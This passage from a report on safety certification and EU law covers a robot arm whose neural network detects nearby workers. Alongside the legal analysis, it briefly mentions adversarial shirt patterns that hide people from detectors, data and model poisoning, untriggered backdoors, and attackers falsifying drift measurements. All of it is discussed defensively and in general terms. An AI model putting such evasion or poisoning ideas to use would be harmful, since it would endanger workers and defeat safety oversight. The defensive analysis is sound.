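The same limit would be useless for the arm. A network that misses one person in 1,000 has a detection rate of 99.9 per cent. If that rate fell by almost 10 percentage points, the network would miss about 100 times as many people and could still pass.

Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 among the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024. They also do not replace a functional safety assessment, because FDA authorisation does not give a component a systematic capability under IEC 61508.

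Faster approval can also lead to more mistakes. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of making the network less safe, a manufacturer that updates monthly has an 11 per cent chance of at least one such update in a year. With weekly updates, the chance is 41 per cent. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) proposes choosing the schedule that brings the most improvement while keeping unsafe updates within a fixed limit. Its method estimates the risks using data from earlier training runs, which the manufacturer of a new arm may not have.

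### ARC-2 and continuous compliance

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose measuring continuously how far a robot has moved from its certified condition. They treat that condition as a region B, which includes the surroundings in which the robot passed its tests. If S(t) is the robot's state at time t, the difference is

Δ(t) = the smallest distance from S(t) to any point in B

Suppose the arm's certified processing time is 15 to 25 milliseconds. A measurement of 22 milliseconds is within that range, so the difference is zero, while a measurement of 27 gives a difference of 2. In practice, the robot would need many such measurements, and Eide and Holt accept that nobody can combine them into one precise number. If a model keeps changing, they suggest comparing it with a range of changes approved in advance, as the FDA's plans do.

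If the robot's behaviour moves too far from B, the system automatically restricts what the robot may do, but only a person can approve wider permissions. If the factory has changed instead, for example because it has new lighting, someone must recertify the robot for the new conditions or revise the conditions of use.

ARC-2 also separates withdrawing permission from stopping. If permission is withdrawn while a robot is lifting a patient, the robot should slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and ask a qualified person to take over, rather than simply freeze. It would make a controlled stop only if nobody took over. A collision or excessive force could still trigger an immediate stop.

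Nobody has shown that ARC-2 works. Eide and Holt provide no tests or thresholds, and they leave open whether the function that withdraws permission needs its own SIL. They also warn that attackers could falsify the measurements to stop a robot or to hide a change. Even accurate measurements could miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Protecting people until the fix is ready

The factory needs protection while engineers assess a patch or retrain the network, and the right measure depends on the flaw.

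| Interim measure | Flaw in the update software | Misleading pattern | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the arm from the network | Blocks remote attacks, but not an infected laptop | No effect | No remote updates or monitoring |
| Run the arm more slowly | Little effect on the attack, but gives people more time | Lets the laser scanner protect faster walkers | Lower production |
| Rely on the laser scanner with a longer stopping distance | Protects people if attackers cannot reach the scanner | Removes the need to trust the network | More unnecessary stops |
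| Switch the arm off | Removes the hazard | Removes the hazard | No production |

Slowing the arm lets the scanner protect people who approach faster. Suppose the arm's half-second stopping time consists of 0.1 seconds for the scanner and controller to react and 0.4 seconds for braking. With the same braking force, halving the arm's speed also halves the braking time, so the arm stops in 0.3 seconds. The scanner's limit of 1.2 metres then protects people who approach at up to 4 metres per second, instead of 2.4.

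The factory could instead keep the arm at full speed and extend the scanner's limit to 2 metres, which gives the same protection without the network. But the arm would also stop for every trolley within that distance. If it stopped for trolleys 200 times a day, for 15 seconds each time, the factory would lose 50 minutes of production a day. ISO/IEC describes this kind of conventional backup as safe but "suboptimal".

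Changing the speed or the scanner's limit is itself a change to a safety-related system. If the manufacturer starts assessing it only after someone finds a flaw, the factory may have to switch the arm off until the assessment is finished. The manufacturer should therefore test a slow mode and a scanner-only mode before it sells the arm, and explain in the safety manual when to use each one. A supervisor could then switch modes within minutes, using a control on the arm that an attacker on the network cannot reach.

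## Protection against corruption in European law

Under IEC 61508, the robot arm's manufacturer has to consider attacks but does not necessarily have to prevent them. European law is stricter. From 20 January 2027, anyone who places a new machine on the European Union (EU) market must protect its safety-critical software and data against both accidents and attackers. This duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software, notes that a correction moved the date from 14 to 20 January. Dealers can still sell arms that the manufacturer placed on the market under the old directive.

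Two other EU laws are relevant to the arm. Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks on AI systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in products that contain software.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements for machines. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", applies whether radiation or an attacker flips a bit in the weights. It has five requirements:

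- Connecting another device, such as a technician's laptop, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Hardware that provides access to critical software, such as a service port, needs adequate protection, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in it.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately.
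- The machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and make this information easily accessible at all times.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

These requirements cover the weights whether they are classed as software or data. The controller could display the weights' fingerprint on a screen and record every change to them, whether it is an approved update or a compressed version that a technician installed without authorisation. The Regulation does not define "adequate" protection, so the manufacturer has to justify choices such as how often the controller rechecks the weights in working memory.

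Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks call for it. IEC 61508 does not require a design that withstands foreseeable attacks.

The control system must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload, in case an authority asks for it. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This appears to rule out a "false alarm" button that gradually trains the arm not to respond to someone.

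It is less clear how far these sections cover attacks that do not change the installed files. Section 1.1.9 protects "data" that are critical for compliance, not only data stored on the machine, so it arguably covers the training images. But a printed pattern on a shirt corrupts neither software nor data. Section 1.2.1 fits that case better because it covers external influences, whether malicious or unintended, so it could apply even to a worker who wears the shirt with no intent to interfere with the system.

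If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. The manufacturer might argue that this applies because nobody knows how to make a network resist every pattern. This would be a weak excuse for selling the arm without a laser scanner, since the scanner is available and doesn't depend on recognising anyone.

### When an outside body must assess the detector

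Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems.

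The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover any component whose behaviour comes from training, or only components that keep changing after sale. The narrower reading would exclude the arm's network, because its weights are frozen. Annex III slightly supports the narrower reading, since it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during the machine's life.

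The consequences also depend on whether the manufacturer sells the detector separately.

| | Detector sold separately | Detector built into the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving | Notified body required | Notified body required for the detector |
| Not self-evolving | Notified body required unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement | Manufacturer can assess the arm alone |

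The lower left cell follows from Part B of Annex I, which lists protective devices that detect people but has no matching entry for a detector inside a machine. Therefore, on the narrow reading, the manufacturer could apparently avoid an outside assessment by building the network into the arm, although a worker the network failed to detect would be hurt just as badly.

Self-evolving systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, allow people to correct them at any time, and record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. At 30 images per second, the arm would make about 946 million decisions a year. Recording a time and a score for each, in 16 bytes, would take about 15 gigabytes. Keeping every image at 100 kilobytes would take about 95 terabytes. The Regulation does not specify which is necessary, but the images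 could help to explain why the network missed someone, whereas the scores would show only that it did.

### EN 50742 and its two approaches

EN 50742, *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption*, is meant to help manufacturers meet the new requirements. According to CENELEC, it addresses section 1.1.9 and the parts of section 1.2.1 on external influences and logs. If the EU publishes a reference to EN 50742 as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a machine built to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

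CENELEC members could comment on the first draft until 27 February 2026. By early October they were voting on the final draft, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* (2026). Manufacturers can choose between two approaches. Approach A is a three-step threat analysis designed for machine builders. Approach B relies on IEC 62443 and suits companies that already use it.

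The arm's manufacturer would first list what needs protection, such as the AI model's weights, the update port and the connection between the scanner and the brakes. It would then compare the attackers' abilities with the effort an attack requires, given how exposed the arm is and how much time an attacker would have. Finally, it would combine this result with how severe the injury could be to choose a safety-related security level (SRSL) for each safety function. The levels run from SRSL 0, for completely isolated systems, to SRSL 3, for attacks that are highly likely to succeed.

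An SRSL takes account of how badly someone could be hurt, unlike the security levels in IEC 62443, but it still depends on a judgement about how likely an attack is to succeed.

The draft also explains what counts as evidence of intervention. Logs must be readable, and a manufacturer that uses its own binary format has to document it well enough for others to write a converter. If digital recording is not reasonably possible, a broken seal can serve as evidence.

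IBF Solutions describes mostly conventional measures, including closed ports, strong authentication, signatures, secure boot and safe updates. These would protect the weights file, but none would stop a misleading pattern or reveal a poisoned image with a correct label. CENELEC notes that the standard doesn't cover the safety of control systems, so an arm could comply with it and still fail to detect kneeling workers.

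### The cost of security on a wireless link

*Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) measured how the draft's levels would affect wireless safety communication. A wireless sensor sent data to a gateway, which passed it to an industrial controller over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network. The researchers chose the cryptography for each level themselves, from none at SRSL 0 to encryption on both links at SRSL 3. They timed 10,000 cycles for each combination.

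The table shows the delay between the gateway and the controller in milliseconds.

| Connection | Average without safety protocol | Average at SRSL 0 | Average at SRSL 3 | Longest at SRSL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1.78 | 4.29 | 4.12 | 9.80 |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 3.23 | 5.47 | 5.45 | 76.81 |
| Private 5G | 15.36 | 27.02 | 30.88 | 59.44 |

The safety protocol added more delay than the cryptography because it requires a reply to each message. On the link from the sensor to the gateway, cryptography added only 0.36 milliseconds.

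The longer messages were a bigger problem. On a link that repeats every 5 milliseconds, each radio track between the sensors and the gateway could serve eight devices without the safety protocol, four with it, and two after the researchers added a 4-byte authentication code. The safety data caused the first halving, though in their abstract Beuster and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to cryptography.

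Suppose the arm's stop signal can take at most 40 milliseconds, and a watchdog timer stops the arm if no valid message arrives in that time. Ethernet met this limit even in the slowest cycle. Both wireless networks sometimes exceeded it, which would stop the arm unnecessarily but not endanger anyone. The researchers prefer private 5G to Wi-Fi 6 because its delays are more predictable, but its average delay of 31 milliseconds would leave little margin. The tests were also short. At one message every 50 milliseconds, 10,000 messages take about eight minutes, so a full working day might include longer delays.

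The scanner's own wire to the brakes would avoid these delays and, if it is isolated well enough, might also qualify for SRSL 0.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in products that an outside body must assess by law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* summarises.

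The article requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, which IEC 61508 does not mention. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pretrained components, whereas ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses it to mean attacks on the training data. A manufacturer that checks compliance by matching terms between the two documents could overlook one of these attacks.

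The word "appropriate" in Article 15 of the AI Act is as vague as "adequate" in the Machinery Regulation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies legal and technical shortcomings in Article 15 and is intended to help people develop standards and ways of measuring compliance. One difficulty is that machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both natural changes and attacks, while Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter. If a robot arm fails to detect someone in a patterned shirt, a researcher would call this a lack of robustness, but a lawyer might treat it as a cybersecurity problem.

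### How the 2026 amendments changed the dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a different section of the Act's annex, so Article 15 will not apply directly to the robot arm.

Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. It must make these additions apply by 2 August 2028. The arm's manufacturer will therefore have to meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 for up to 18 months before any binding rule for machinery explicitly covers data poisoning or adversarial examples.

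The new requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, which makes the meaning of "self-evolving" more important. If the arm's built-in network does not need an outside assessment, it may not be high-risk, and the rules on poisoning and adversarial examples might never apply to it.

The 2026 amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that only improves performance or convenience has no safety function. If the manufacturer bases its SIL 2 claim on the laser scanner alone and uses the network only to avoid abrupt stops, the network might fall outside the definition, provided that the scanner still protects people when the network fails.

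### Vulnerabilities and updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to products with digital elements, from baby monitors to industrial controllers. Manufacturers must design them securely, keep a list of software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period is normally at least five years, which is short for a robot arm that may work for 20 years.

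Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new functions. This also makes it easier to revalidate the arm after a patch.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. This duty also covers products sold earlier.

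The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A network's failure to recognise people in a certain shirt might qualify. If it does, the manufacturer would have to report attacks that use the shirt and correct the weakness without delay, although retraining and testing the network could take months. The interim measures for the arm, such as relying on the scanner, would then matter for legal reasons as well as for safety.

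### What the arm's manufacturer must show

| Law | What the manufacturer must show for the arm | Who else is involved | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, section 1.1.9 | The arm protects and identifies its weights and safety software, and records every intervention | A notified body, if the detector counts as self-evolving | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, section 1.2.1 | The stop function withstands foreseeable attacks, and the log covers five years | The same | 20 January 2027 |
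| AI Act, Article 15, through the Machinery Regulation | If the network is high-risk, it has appropriate accuracy and protection against poisoning and adversarial examples | The Commission, which must first write the requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | The manufacturer reports vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | The authorities that receive the reports | 11 September 2026 |
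| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | The arm is secure by design, and the manufacturer fixes vulnerabilities and supplies updates | An outside assessor for some product categories | 11 December 2027 |

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole machine by signing the declaration of conformity. It cannot pass this responsibility to the firm that annotated the images, so it needs a contract that gives it access to the firm's records. A factory that builds an arm for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

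One measure can help with several of these laws. For example, a signed weights file protects against corruption under the Machinery Regulation and is also useful evidence under the Cyber Resilience Act. Certificates from certain European cybersecurity schemes count as evidence for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, as far as they cover those sections.

A similar shortcut connects the Cyber Resilience Act with the AI Act. Under the provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, a high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but not those on accuracy and robustness. The provision refers to Article 15 itself, so it is unclear whether it will cover the separate requirements that the Commission writes for machinery.

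All three laws require more than compliance with IEC 61508. The manufacturer must also build the arm to withstand foreseeable attacks, make it record interventions, and deal with vulnerabilities for years after the sale. But the laws do not replace the standard, because they set no failure rates and do not specify how to develop software for a SIL 2 function.

### Duplication and missing standards

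Before the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer could face two sets of obligations for the same AI safety component, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. EUROGIP expects that a single manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine, but says this will depend on what the Commission writes.

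Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments to it are "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly delayed the requirements. This seems too harsh for machinery, where the amendments removed a real duplication. However, they did not remove the overlap between the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation.

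Trade unionists object for the opposite reason. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the amendments leave protection against such failures uncertain until 2028, and that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude systems like this brake.

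The limbo partly results from the general delay, since the AI Act's rules would not have applied to such products before August 2027 anyway. The unions' concern about the Commission being late is stronger, because the postponed rules for other products will take effect on 2 August 2028 without further legislation, while machinery manufacturers cannot comply with their requirements until the Commission writes them.

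The EU gave the late preparation of standards as one reason for postponing the AI Act's rules. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can instead rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, once those are available. Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

In the meantime, manufacturers have to assess the risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also consider the state of science and technology. For the arm, that would include published research on clothes that hide people from detectors, even though no harmonised standard yet requires tests with such clothes.
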